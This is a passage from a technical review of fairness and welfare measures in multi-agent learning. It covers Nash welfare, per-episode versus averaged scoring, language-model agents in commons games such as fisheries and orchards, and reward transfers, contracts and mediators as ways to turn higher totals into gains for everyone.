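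The learners that used estimates still divided rewards more evenly than those that used true rewards, at similar totals. With estimates, the poorest agent got 101 instead of 1 under benevolence, 121 instead of 16 under social value orientation, and 224 instead of 117 under inequity aversion. With every learner, the two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others, so their returns were about twice as high.

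This division is best by some measures but not by others. Suppose that five agents eat 1,200 apples in total, however they divide them. Total reward is highest, at 2,400, if the two high-value agents eat everything. The lowest return is highest if each high-value agent eats 150 apples and each of the others eats 300, which gives everyone a return of 300 and a total of 1,500. Nash welfare (leaving aside the added 1) is highest when everyone eats 240. Doubling an agent's reward doubles the product for every division, so the ranking of divisions stays the same. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a practical advantage, since designers need not put different agents' rewards on the same scale.

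The agents with true rewards could see that some apples were worth more, but they did not act on the difference either. The experiment therefore can't show whether wrong estimates would mislead agents that do act on it. It also doesn't settle whether a reward of 2 means that an agent benefits twice as much, which is a question about comparing utilities.

### Averaging before or after applying the measure

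Nash welfare, like the equality measure, depends on whether one averages over episodes before or after computing it. If two agents alternate between returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10), each averages 5, so their average returns have a Gini coefficient of 0 and a product of 5 × 5 = 25. In each individual episode, the Gini coefficient is 0.5, the maximum for two agents with nonnegative returns, and the product is 10 × 0 = 0.

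A researcher can apply a welfare function W to the average returns, W(E[R]), or average the welfare of each episode, E[W(R)]. The order makes no difference for total reward, since both calculations give 10, but it can reverse a ranking under other measures. For example, if the alternative is a steady (4, 4), with a product of 16, averaging the returns first favours alternation, while scoring each episode first favours the steady outcome.

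Mohamed and colleagues average returns across episodes before computing Nash welfare, because the same agents meet in every episode and can make up for a bad episode in later ones. Averaging first is essential in Escape Room, where someone has to take a loss in every successful episode. Scoring each episode separately would give fixed roles and perfect turn-taking the same Nash welfare, 6.96. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also averages first, and the log-return study of Cleanup does so within each starting position.

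Fan and colleagues argue for scoring each episode before averaging, because a policy that looks fair on average rewards can still be unfair in every episode. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, in *Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, give the example of power plants that supply different parts of a city. A surplus tomorrow does little to help a neighbourhood without electricity today. Their work concerns fairness between a team's objectives, but the same arithmetic applies to fairness between agents.

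Scoring each episode can favour a policy that is Pareto-dominated in average returns. In the example above, the steady outcome scores higher even though both agents average 4 under it and 5 by alternating. Chouaki and colleagues point out the same problem, with an example in which a policy with average returns of (4, 3) scores higher than one with (4.5, 3.5). If agents care only about their long-run averages, they would all choose the second policy. If they need something in each episode, the averages leave out what matters to them, and the objection no longer applies.

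The definition of Nash welfare also matters under the per-episode convention. The product and the geometric mean of average returns always give the same ranking, but the rankings can differ when each measure is computed per episode and then averaged. For example, one set of learners might get (4, 4) in every episode, and another might get (1, 1) or (6, 6) with equal probability. The second has the higher average product (18.5 against 16), but the first has the higher average geometric mean (4 against 3.5). Chouaki and colleagues use the product, and Fan and colleagues use the geometric mean.

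Scoring each episode also makes the best average Nash welfare harder to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that even approximating it closely is intractable in general, because the problem includes dividing indivisible goods fairly. When Nash welfare is applied to average returns instead, a policy can give an item to each of two agents half the time, which in effect makes the item divisible.

Neither order of averaging accounts for how long an agent waits for its turn. Whether two agents swap roles after every episode or every 50 episodes, their average returns are (5, 5) and each episode is equally unequal. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a game where agents compete for a prize that is worth most to a sole winner. It scored turn-taking by sliding a window across the episodes, with one episode per agent, and checking whether each agent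 won once within the window. With ten agents, simple learners coordinated about as well as if only two of the ten had taken turns properly.

A follow-up, *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), compared such scores with a standard fairness measure, the average return divided by the highest return. With three or more agents, the learners scored above 0.92 on this measure but took turns worse than agents that acted at random. Papadopoulos and colleagues deliberately chose a simple algorithm that tends to coordinate badly, so the result is better evidence about the fairness measure than about what learning agents can do.

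Windows also allow a compromise between the two orders of averaging, which is to add up each agent's rewards within each window, apply the welfare function to those totals, and average the results over windows. With a window of two episodes, agents that alternate every episode always have totals of (10, 10), while agents that swap every 50 episodes almost always have (20, 0) or (0, 20). For vehicles that share a one-lane bridge, the window should be no longer than a driver can reasonably wait.

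## Language-model agents sharing a river, an orchard and a fishery

The agents in the earlier experiments learned a game by playing it thousands of times. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can play without this training. At every step, software describes the situation to the model in text, and the model replies with an action. Researchers score groups of these agents with the same measures they use for the trained agents. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on new versions of Cleanup and Commons Harvest in which agents must discover some of the rules.

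In OpenCleanup, agents make cleaning tools by picking up two basic tools in the right order. Only seven of the 16 possible pairs work, and the game reshuffles them in every episode. In OpenHarvest, an apple's value and how fast it grows back depend on its colour and ripeness. An episode has five trials of up to 400 steps, all with the same map and rules. Agents carry their discoveries and a short list of lessons from one trial to the next, but they can't talk to each other or see each other's scores. The instructions tell each agent that only what it eats counts.

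In the main experiment, each team consisted of five copies of one model and played three episodes of each game. With so few episodes, small differences between models mean little.

### How many agents clean

The effective number of cleaners measures how widely a team shares the cleaning. If agent *i* clears a share sᵢ of all the waste that its team clears, the effective number is

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²).

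If each of the five agents clears 10 of 50 tiles, every share is 0.2, the squares add up to 0.2 and the effective number is 5. If one agent clears 30 tiles, two clear 10 each and two clear none, the squares add up to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. The effective number is then about 2.3, even though three agents cleaned. The formula is Jain's index multiplied by the number of agents, so like Jain's index it ignores the total amount cleaned.

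The effective number fell over the trials for nearly every model. It can fall because agents have divided the work sensibly or because some have stopped helping, so Guo and colleagues compared it with total cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and maintained their returns, which suggests specialization. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and two other models cleaned less and earned less, which suggests free-riding. In one trial with a GPT-6-Luna team, one agent cleared 49 tiles and ate nothing, while another ate 39 apples and never entered the river.

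The measure counts only tiles that an agent clears completely. Agents must lighten dark waste twice before they can clear it, and lightening earns no credit. In one trial of a GPT-6-Sol team, an agent saw one teammate clear 12 tiles while two others lightened waste 15 times. Based on those observations, the effective number is 1, although three agents were working.

### High returns and an even split

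The Claude Opus 5.5 teams had the highest mean return in both games and one of the most even distributions, so total reward and equality need not conflict. In OpenCleanup, GPT-6-Sol's teams divided their apples just as evenly but had far fewer. The teams with the lowest returns were the most unequal, though the Gini coefficient is unreliable when there is little to divide, since a team that eats only one apple gets the maximum score for inequality.

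In OpenHarvest, the mean return per agent was 13.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other models. Most of Claude Opus 5.5's lead came from waiting until each apple was at its most valuable stage, rather than from sparing the orchard. It earned 0.84 points per apple, and the others earned 0.61 to 0.73. Dividing returns by points per apple gives about 16 apples per agent for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 14 for the others. Its agents also kept the orchard alive longer than the other teams did, but every team exhausted it before the end of every trial.

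A change can raise the mean and lower the Gini coefficient without being a Pareto improvement. For example, a change in two agents' returns from (2, 14) to (9, 9) raises the mean from 8 to 9 and makes the division equal, but the second agent loses 5. To show that one five-agent team's outcome Pareto-dominates another's, one would have to compare the returns position by position, as if the same agent held each position in both teams.

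### One cooperative agent in a mixed team

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, the Claude Opus 5.5 agent did a growing share of the cleaning, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. The mixed team gathered more apples than every single-model team except Claude Opus 5.5's. However, Claude Opus 5.5 earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

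A Pareto comparison needs the same agents in both outcomes, so the mixed team's higher total is not evidence of a Pareto improvement over the weaker uniform teams, which have different members. Suppose there are 25 agents, five copies of each of the five models, which can form either five uniform teams or five mixed ones. Switching from uniform to mixed teams makes the Claude agents worse off and the agents that benefit from their cleaning better off, so neither arrangement Pareto-dominates the other. The total for all 25 agents is higher with mixed teams only if the mixed team's leads over the four weaker uniform teams add up to more than its shortfall against the Claude team.

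In another experiment, Guo and colleagues used only GPT-6-Luna agents, telling some to care about the whole group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperative agent earned more than the agents in an entirely selfish team, since apples grow only if someone cleans the river. If its selfish teammates also ate more than they would have without a cleaner, which seems likely, its cleaning was a Pareto improvement on selfish play. The Claude agent's low return in the mixed team therefore does not show that it would have done better by refusing to clean.

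In OpenHarvest, one restrained agent could not help the group. The mixed team stripped the orchard as fast as the weaker uniform teams, and the Claude agent's return fell to the others' level. That agent's notes after one trial include the lesson "Apples held back mostly go to others."

### GovSim's measures and a composite score

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) is a 2024 test in which language models share a fishery. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) describe its rules in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately and then discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100, so the group can take half of the stock each month without shrinking it. A run ends after 12 months, or earlier if the stock collapses.

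| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Survival time | months that the lake lasts, up to 12 |
| Survival rate | share of runs that last all 12 months |
| Gain | average total catch per agent |
| Equality | one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' catches |
| Over-use | share of individual catches above the sustainable limit |

The formula for over-use compares each agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. If five agents each take 18 of 100 fish, only 10 remain, yet over-use is zero because no single catch exceeds the group limit of 50. Dividing that limit by the number of agents would give each a share of 10, and all five catches would count as over-use.

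Shen and colleagues combine the five measures into one score. They rescale each measure so that its best value is 1, then give survival time, survival rate and low over-use a weight of one quarter each, and gain and equality one eighth each. On a scale of 100, a group that always survives without over-use scores at least 75, regardless of its gain and equality.

Suppose that the highest possible total catch is 600 and that two groups of three agents both earn those 75 points. The first group's catches are (110, 200, 290), so its gain is at the maximum and its equality is 0.8. The second group's catches are (160, 160, 160), so its gain is 0.8 of the maximum and its equality is 1. Both groups score 97.5. The first group catches 120 more in total, but its poorest agent catches 50 less. The composite score does not show this trade-off, because its weights count the two outcomes as equally good.

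A Pareto improvement can lower the score. If catches change from (100, 100, 100) to (100, 100, 130), the increase in gain adds about 0.6 points, but the drop in equality subtracts about 0.8.

Shen and colleagues used the composite score to test whether language models cooperate better when their prompts describe the agents as friendly rather than hostile. For teams of three GPT-4.1 agents, the difference was more than 80 points. Gain and equality together are worth only 25 points, so most of that difference must come from survival and over-use. Friendly attitudes raised the score of Qwen-3-32B teams by 24.7 points (95% interval −13.7 to 63.4), and a change of that size could come from any of the measures.

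### When the lake cannot feed everyone

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) changed the fishery so that agents can starve. Each of the five agents needs seven fish per round, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out permanently. The agents can propose laws, written as short programs, and vote on them. A law may limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member.

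When fish were plentiful, law-making raised the share of runs that reached the twelfth round without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, although this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls to 56, so the sustainable catch is 28, enough for four agents. Rehm tested four arrangements in that version, with 40 runs each:

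| Arrangement | Reached the end without starvation | Reached the end with at least one member | Average members left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 25.0% | 0.45 |
| Majority vote, extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% | 0.82 |
| One agent enacts laws alone | 15.0% | 27.5% | 0.47 |
| Majority vote, treasury of 100 fish | 27.5% | 32.5% | 1.40 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury tie on the main survival score, with 11 successful runs each. All 11 groups with extended reasoning expelled members, while 10 of the 11 with a treasury kept all five. The score penalizes only starvation, so a run can count as a success even if the group expels members. In the first arrangement, the only successful group voted to expel four of its five members.

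The average number of members left shows that groups with extended reasoning shrank more than was needed to preserve the lake. Their 40 runs ended with about 33 members in total. Four runs reached the end despite starvation, with at least one member each, which leaves at most 29 members for the 11 successful runs, or at most 2.6 per run. Groups with the treasury kept more members on average, but they also had more to divide, so the comparison does not show that the other groups could have kept everyone. Efficiency was also similar in the two arrangements, at 43% and 45%, so it would not have shown the difference either.

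Expelling an agent that would otherwise have survived is not a Pareto improvement. But if all five agents will starve unless one leaves, a law that expels one at random raises each agent's chance of survival from zero to 80%. That is a Pareto improvement in expected outcomes, so all five have a reason to vote for the law beforehand. If the law instead named the agent to be expelled, that agent would have no such reason.

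Rehm's voting experiments fit this reasoning only in part. Models approved a law 8% of the time when a preview showed that it would expel a named agent immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. In a follow-up, approval was still only 15% when the preview of an immediate expulsion gave the number of agents but no names, so delay mattered more than anonymity. Naming the target of a delayed expulsion lowered approval by 39 percentage points when the target was the voter and by about 6 when it was someone else.

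### A boss who moves last

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power than the rest. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can take up to $30 per round, and whatever they leave doubles, up to a maximum of $120. An agent's payoff in a round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves.

An agent gains 33 cents from each dollar it takes and loses 25 cents of its share of the pool, so within a single round it does better by taking more. For the group, however, a dollar left in the pool is worth three times as much as a dollar taken. If nobody takes anything, each agent gets $30 per round, or $360 over the game. If each takes $15, the pool still recovers fully, but each agent gets only $20 per round, or $240 over the game.

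Borah, following GovSim, measures efficiency by comparing the amount taken with the largest amount the group could take sustainably. Taking 15 each scores 1 and taking nothing scores 0, although all four agents are better off taking nothing. In the game with equal agents, GPT-5 had a higher efficiency than GPT-4o (1.00 against 0.81) but a lower total payoff (925 against 1,052).

In the boss game, three workers choose first, and the boss sees their choices before making its own. GPT-5's total payoff rose from 925 to 942 with a boss, but equality fell from 1.000 to 0.938. At least one agent must have earned less than it did without a boss. Otherwise, the gap between any two agents would have been at most 17, the whole increase in the total, and equality would have been at least 0.986.

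One pattern of play fits the figures closely. For 11 rounds, each worker takes 9 and the boss takes 30, and in the last round everyone takes 30. This gives a total of 942 and an equality of 0.939. Each worker earns about 216, down from 231 in the game with equal agents, while the boss earns about 293. The total rises because the workers reduce their take by more than the boss's extra take. Reporting only the total would make the change look like an improvement, even though only the boss benefits.

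A boss lowered the total for the other four models in Borah's main comparison. Results were worse when the last agent to move was a king, who may take everything left. GPT-5's pool then collapsed in every run, usually within four rounds, and the total fell to 185. Equality was 0.952, slightly higher than with a boss. The total was so small and so evenly split that no agent can have averaged more than about 55, so even the king was far worse off than a worker in the boss game.

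### Social measures as feedback for a model that writes policies

A language model can also write a program that controls the agents. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, asked two models to write one program for all ten agents in a game and to revise it three times. The program can give agents different jobs. After each test, the model saw either the average reward per agent alone or that reward with four measures from the 2017 commons game (efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace) and a short definition of each. In both cases, Gallego told the model to maximize reward per agent.

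The games were Cleanup and Gathering. In this version of Cleanup, each use of the cleaning beam reduces the agent's reward by 1. In Gathering, apples reappear on a timer and agents can shoot rivals. The table shows total reward per step, with the range across runs in brackets.

| Game and model | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 (1.16–2.57) | 2.75 (1.44–3.49) |
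| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 (1.04–1.32) | 1.37 (1.16–1.73) |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 (4.48–4.63) | 4.59 (4.50–4.65) |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 (3.39–3.56) | 3.53 (1.60–4.58) |

The extra measures raised average total reward in Cleanup by 54% with Gemini and 20% with Claude, and made almost no difference in Gathering. Gallego explains that the total alone does not show whether a low score in Cleanup comes from too few cleaners or too many. Too few cleaners leave no apples late in the episode, which lowers sustainability. Too many cleaners lower equality, because cleaners give up reward to do work that benefits the pickers. A low total in Gathering does not have this ambiguity.

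This explanation is plausible, and the programs support it. With the extra measures, the model wrote a rule that assigned more cleaners when pollution was high, whereas with reward alone it fixed in advance which agents could clean. But Gallego did not test the measures one at a time. Efficiency can't have helped, since with ten agents and 1,000 steps it equals the average reward divided by 100. The written definitions of the measures may also have given the model ideas, regardless of the scores.

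The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the ranges overlap and each setting had only three independent runs. A follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), started from a similar set-up that also showed the model the social measures. Before any improvements, Gemini averaged 1.93 per step in Cleanup, closer to the earlier result for reward alone than to 2.75.

In the follow-up, another model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions that the policy-writing model received. It kept a change only if the change improved a chosen objective, which was either total reward or the lowest return. With Gemini in Cleanup, the results averaged over two runs were:

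| Objective | Total reward per step | Equality | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Lowest return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

Aiming to maximize the lowest return instead of total reward reduced total reward by about 1% and raised the worst-off agent's return from a large loss to nearly the average. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the policy writer, the reduction was 18%. In all four runs with this objective, two for each policy writer, the policy writer introduced a way to share the cleaning, usually by rotating it. This happened in none of the four runs that aimed to maximize total reward.

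Switching the objective from total reward to the lowest return was still not a Pareto improvement. If three agents in the total-reward group did the cleaning and each ended at −211, the other seven averaged about 548. With the lowest return as the objective, every agent ended close to 316, so each of those seven would lose more than 200.

One run in the follow-up also produced perfect equality with no benefit to any agent. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a simpler method that revised only the prompt, with the lowest individual return as the objective. All ten agents cleaned and none ate. The equality measure was 1, and each agent lost about 287.

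## Payments and mediators that turn a higher total into a gain for everyone

In many of the experiments above, a method that raised total reward left some agents worse off, and the winners had no way to compensate them. If agents can transfer reward to one another, and the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains, a group can maximize its total and then divide it in any way. This is the best defence of total reward as an objective, because the Pareto-efficient outcomes are then exactly those with the highest total.

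### When only the highest total is efficient

Payments move reward between agents without changing the total, so the earlier argument still shows that an outcome with the highest total is efficient. Conversely, if an outcome has returns R₁, …, Rₙ whose total is g > 0 below the maximum, the agents can switch to a joint policy that reaches the maximum and pay one another until each agent *i* has Rᵢ + g/n. These amounts add up to the maximum, so the payments balance. Every agent gains g/n, so any outcome below the maximum is dominated.

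In the four-outcome example, C, with returns (4, 4), was efficient without payments. With payments, the agents can move to A, with returns (9, 1), and the first can pay the second 4, so that both have 5. This works only if most of each payment arrives. If half is lost, the first agent can give up at most 5 without doing worse than in C, and the second receives only 2.5. The returns are then (4, 3.5), which leaves the second agent worse off than in C, so C is efficient again.

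In Unfair Coins, payments let the agents divide the highest total as (0.5, 0.5), whereas equality without payments left them with (0.28, 0.28). Because equality no longer reduces the total, someone who wants equal returns and someone who cares only about the total can agree on how the agents should behave and need to argue only about the payment.

### Possible and actual compensation

A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. If payments are lossless, a change passes exactly when it raises the total. A researcher who reports a higher total has therefore shown at most that compensation was possible, and only if the game has a means of payment.

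The pattern of play that fits GPT-5's results in Borah's boss game gives the boss about 62 more than the game without a boss, and each of the three workers about 15 less. The boss could repay all three workers and keep about 17, but it has no reason to.

One way to make the winners pay is to give every agent a veto. Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, studies agents that vote on a decision and keep a default option unless they all agree on another. Before the vote, they can sign contracts that pay out if a particular option wins. An agreement is stable if no group of agents can profitably upset it. Kavner proves that a stable agreement always exists, and that every stable agreement the agents would voluntarily reach selects an option with the highest total.

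In Kavner's example, the default gives five agents (4, 1, 3, 2, 3), a total of 13, and the alternative gives them (2, 1, 2, 1, 11), a total of 17. Three agents would lose from the alternative and only the fifth would gain. The fifth agent pays the losers 2, 1 and 1, which brings them back to what the default gave them, and keeps the entire gain of 4, ending up with 7 instead of 3.

### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

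Payments can also change how agents behave. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) let agents sign a binding agreement before the game to share their rewards, with each agent keeping a fraction *s* and the others splitting the rest equally. They look for the largest *s* at which cooperating, which produces the group's best outcome, is still a dominant strategy, meaning that each agent does best by cooperating whatever the others do.

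Take a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4, mutual cooperation gives 3 each, mutual defection gives 1 each and an exploited cooperator gets 0. After the transfers, an agent's choices are worth the following:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Other agent cooperates | 3*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 | 4*s* |
| Other agent defects | 4(1 − *s*) | *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 |

Cooperation is better in both rows if *s* is below three quarters, and the choices tie at exactly three quarters. When both agents cooperate, their payments cancel and each has 3, which is a Pareto improvement on mutual defection.

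If each agent's cooperation benefits everyone else equally, the limit falls as the group grows. With the same payoffs, it is 3/(*n* + 2), which is three fifths for three agents and one quarter for ten. But if the agents form a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, the limit stays at three quarters for any group size, provided that each agent pays only the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it.

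The agreement that Willis and colleagues describe as benefiting all participants does so in the symmetric games, where all agents gain equally from leaving mutual defection, but not in one of their own examples, an irregular game for three agents. Without transfers, that game's only pure-strategy equilibrium gives the agents returns of 8, 2 and 8. Under the transfers that the paper's algorithm finds, all three cooperate and end up with 9.92, 5.41 and 6.67. The total rises from 18 to 22, but the third agent loses 1.33, so it would refuse the agreement if it expected to get 8 without it. A further payment could compensate it, but the algorithm looks for the transfers that let agents keep as much of their own reward as possible and does not require each agent to gain.

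Willis and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in the game of Chicken. An agent that expects the other to swerve can get a reward of 4 by staying on course, so it has no reason to sign an agreement that leaves it with 3.

Reward transfers also leave open how to divide the gains fairly. In one example from Willis and colleagues, the first agent's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma above are tripled, so mutual cooperation gives (9, 3) and mutual defection gives (3, 1). Transfers that make cooperation dominant for both agents leave each with 6. Both do better than under mutual defection, but the first agent could object that without transfers, mutual cooperation would give it three times as much as the other. Willis and colleagues suggest adding a "lawyer", a party that collects any reward not needed for incentives and shares it among the agents that cooperated. This could bring the returns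 to (8, 4).

They also suggest paying each agent its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could have formed. In an example by Garrido-Merchán, three agents clear a warehouse and the third has a Shapley value of 6.67, although the group's return rises by 10 when that agent joins last. So even when the total is known, there can be several defensible ways to divide it.

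### Reward exchange in learned games

Willis and colleagues (2025) estimated the same limit for seven learning agents. In Commons Harvest, groups averaged 295 apples when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when each kept 29%. In Clean Up, the estimated limit was about 25%. Exchange did not help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, where the total was highest when one agent defected.

Guo and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of reward exchange that came within 5% of the best total in each SocialJax game. Another agent's reward had to count a quarter as much as an agent's own in Coop Mining, and half as much in Coins. In Open Commons Harvest and Gift Refinement, the agents had to share a fully common reward.

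These results are group totals, so they do not directly show whether each agent gained. The exchange formula does protect a specialist to some extent. In Clean Up, groups at the estimated limit averaged 4,613 apples. If one agent in such a group only cleaned and picked no apples, it would receive 12.5% of everyone else's harvest, or about 577. The other six would average about 673 after transfers. Even the cleaner would get far more than agents do in a group where nobody cleans.

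### Contracts that any agent can refuse

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose payments that depend on what happens in the game. If all the others accept, the payments take effect automatically. If anyone refuses, the agents play the original game. Consider a prisoner's dilemma where each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and its victim loses 3. A suitable contract makes any defector pay the other agent 1.5. Both agents then lose 1.5 if only one defects, and each does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

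Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough set of possible contracts and full information about the game, every equilibrium maximizes total reward. (They use subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out.) The proposer cannot demand so much that another agent would do better by refusing, but it can demand everything up to that point. It therefore receives

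highest total − the sum of what the others would get without a contract.

The theorem guarantees that the contract leaves nobody worse off, but also that only the proposer can gain from it. Christoffersen and colleagues consider this harmless for a fleet of robots with one owner but unfair in other settings. Letting several agents make proposals might be fairer, but an agent could then manipulate its payoff from refusing someone else's proposal, and the equilibria might no longer maximize the total. Limits on the size of payments could also lower the total.

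In their Emergency Merge game, an ambulance approaches a merge behind slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 for every step it spends on the road, while each car loses only 1. If letting the ambulance through delays a car by five steps and saves the ambulance one, the total rises by 95. Without payments, this is not a Pareto improvement, because the car loses 5. If the ambulance pays the car 10, the car has a net gain of 5 and the ambulance a net gain of 90.

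In experiments with groups of two, four and eight agents, contracts clearly raised total reward above that of selfish learners in this game. An improved training method also matched or beat a central controller in nearly all versions of Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge. But Christoffersen and colleagues compare the methods by total reward, so these results do not show that each agent gained. The improved method also weakens the veto. While the proposer learns which contract to offer, the acceptance probabilities of only two other agents, chosen at random, determine whether a contract passes. In a group of eight, the other five agents have no influence on that decision.

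Contracts can also be designed to equalize returns. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) tests this in a coin game where two agents earn different amounts per coin. It reports that one method of learning contracts gave nearly equal returns and high total reward, while contracts learned greedily made the system collapse.

### Is a transferred apple still an apple?

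Kim and Sycara object to counting transferred reward as reward from the task, because an agent that only cleans never eats an apple. They therefore measure fairness by the reward each agent gets from the game itself, while an earlier study of gifts between agents also counted the gifts.

The objection is sound if the payment exists only in the training signal, or if the reward stands for something agents cannot transfer, such as a night's sleep. In those cases the proof about payments does not apply, because it assumes that a payment is worth as much to the recipient as reward from the task. The objection is much weaker if the rewards are money, although a unit of money may not be worth the same to every agent.

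### A mediator that must not harm the agents it acts for

A mediator can improve outcomes without moving any reward between agents, by choosing actions on their behalf. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, propose one that works as follows:

1. Each agent submits an action and indicates whether the mediator may replace it.
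2. The mediator calculates what each delegating agent would get if everyone played the submitted actions.
3. Holding the other agents' actions fixed, it looks for actions that would give every delegating agent at least that much.
4. From these it chooses the actions with the highest total for the delegating agents.

Consider a prisoner's dilemma where each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other agent gets 0. Both agents can safely submit "defect" and delegate, and the mediator then raises their payoffs from (1, 1) to (2, 2). With two agents, delegating an action is never worse than playing it directly, because the mediator acts only if both delegate, and it then leaves neither worse off than under the submitted actions. With three or more, an agent may do better by not delegating. The mediator also guarantees no protection to agents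 that don't delegate, so it may harm them while helping the others.

Earlier work had relied on what McAleer and colleagues call a punishing mediator. It maximizes the total reward if everyone delegates. Otherwise it uses the delegating agents to make the rest as badly off as possible. On a restaurant booking platform, it would send all its users to the restaurant that one independent diner had chosen, so few of them would get a table. The threat may persuade fully rational agents to delegate, but learning agents will sometimes refuse as they explore, and a single refusal hurts everyone.

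McAleer and colleagues compared the two mediators in small games with random rewards. With two agents and two actions each, the punishing mediator reached totals as high as the Pareto mediator's. It did worse with more agents or actions, and in games with many actions very few agents delegated to it. In a restaurant game with 300 restaurants, where the platform did not know most of what diners wanted, the Pareto mediator reached a higher total than a planner that assigned everyone a table. Diners could ignore the mediator's bad suggestions but had to accept the planner's assignments.

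They then tested both mediators in a two-agent version of Cleanup, where each agent decides at the first step whether to delegate for the whole episode:

| Cleanup | Average reward | Minimum reward | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto mediator | much higher than in the original game | much higher than in the original game | always |
| Punishing mediator | similar to the original game | much lower than in the original game | agents never learned to delegate |

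McAleer and colleagues did not apply the no-loss rule in Cleanup, so the first row does not test it. They trained the mediator's joint policy to maximize total reward, and the mediator used that policy whenever both agents delegated. Nothing in its training prevented it from making one agent clean for the other. The higher minimum shows that the poorer agent still earned more than the poorer agent in the original game, and both agents kept delegating, which suggests that neither lost by it. In a less symmetric game, a mediator trained this way might well leave the agent with the worse job at a loss.

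In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator alongside the agents. When they trained it only to maximize the agents' total reward, some agents refused to delegate to it, either because its plans were bad for them or because they could exploit the agents that did delegate. They therefore added constraints to the mediator's training so that each agent would expect at least as much reward from delegating as from acting alone.

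Mediators and contracts also help language models cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas. The models consistently defected when they played once with no such mechanism. Contracts and mediators worked better than repeating the game or showing players each other's past behaviour. The paper also proves that each of these mechanisms can sustain any combination of actions that gives every player more than some equilibrium of the original game does.

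In their trust game, that condition singles out mutual cooperation, but total reward does not. Mutual cooperation gives returns of (10, 10). If only the first player cooperates, the returns are (0, 20), which have the same total. Rational players without a mechanism end up at (4, 4), so only mutual cooperation makes both better off.

### Better off than what?

What a promise that nobody will lose guarantees depends on the baseline outcome. In McAleer and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, suppose that both agents delegate, but the first submits "cooperate" and the second "defect". The returns would be (0, 3). Mutual cooperation has a higher total, 4 instead of 3, but the second agent's return would drop from 3 to 2, so the mediator leaves (0, 3) in place. If payments were possible, the agents could cooperate and the first could pay the second 1.5, which gives (0.5, 3.5). Both would gain, but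 the gap between their returns would still be 3.

The baseline may also depend on the mediator. In Ivanov and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 7. Their mediator cooperates on behalf of its members only if both agents have joined, and otherwise defects. An agent that refuses to join can get no more than 0 against a member, so joining, which gives each agent 2 if both join, looks attractive. If the mediator always cooperated for its members, an agent that refused to join could defect and get 7, and joining would look like a loss of 5.

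Unfair Coins shows how much the choice of baseline can matter when payments are possible. Suppose that the agents move to the highest total, 1 per coin, and split the gain over their starting point equally:

| Starting point | Returns before (green, red) | Returns after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent collects anything | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Both go for every coin | (−0.44, 0.44) | (0.06, 0.94) |
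| Each takes only its own colour | (0.94, 0.06) | (0.94, 0.06) |

In all three cases the agents collect the same coins and nobody loses compared with the starting point. When the starting point is selfish play, red gets almost everything, largely because it can hurt green so much by taking green coins. In the last row the total is already at its maximum, so there is no gain to share. A rule against losses would forbid any payment to red, because it would make green worse off.

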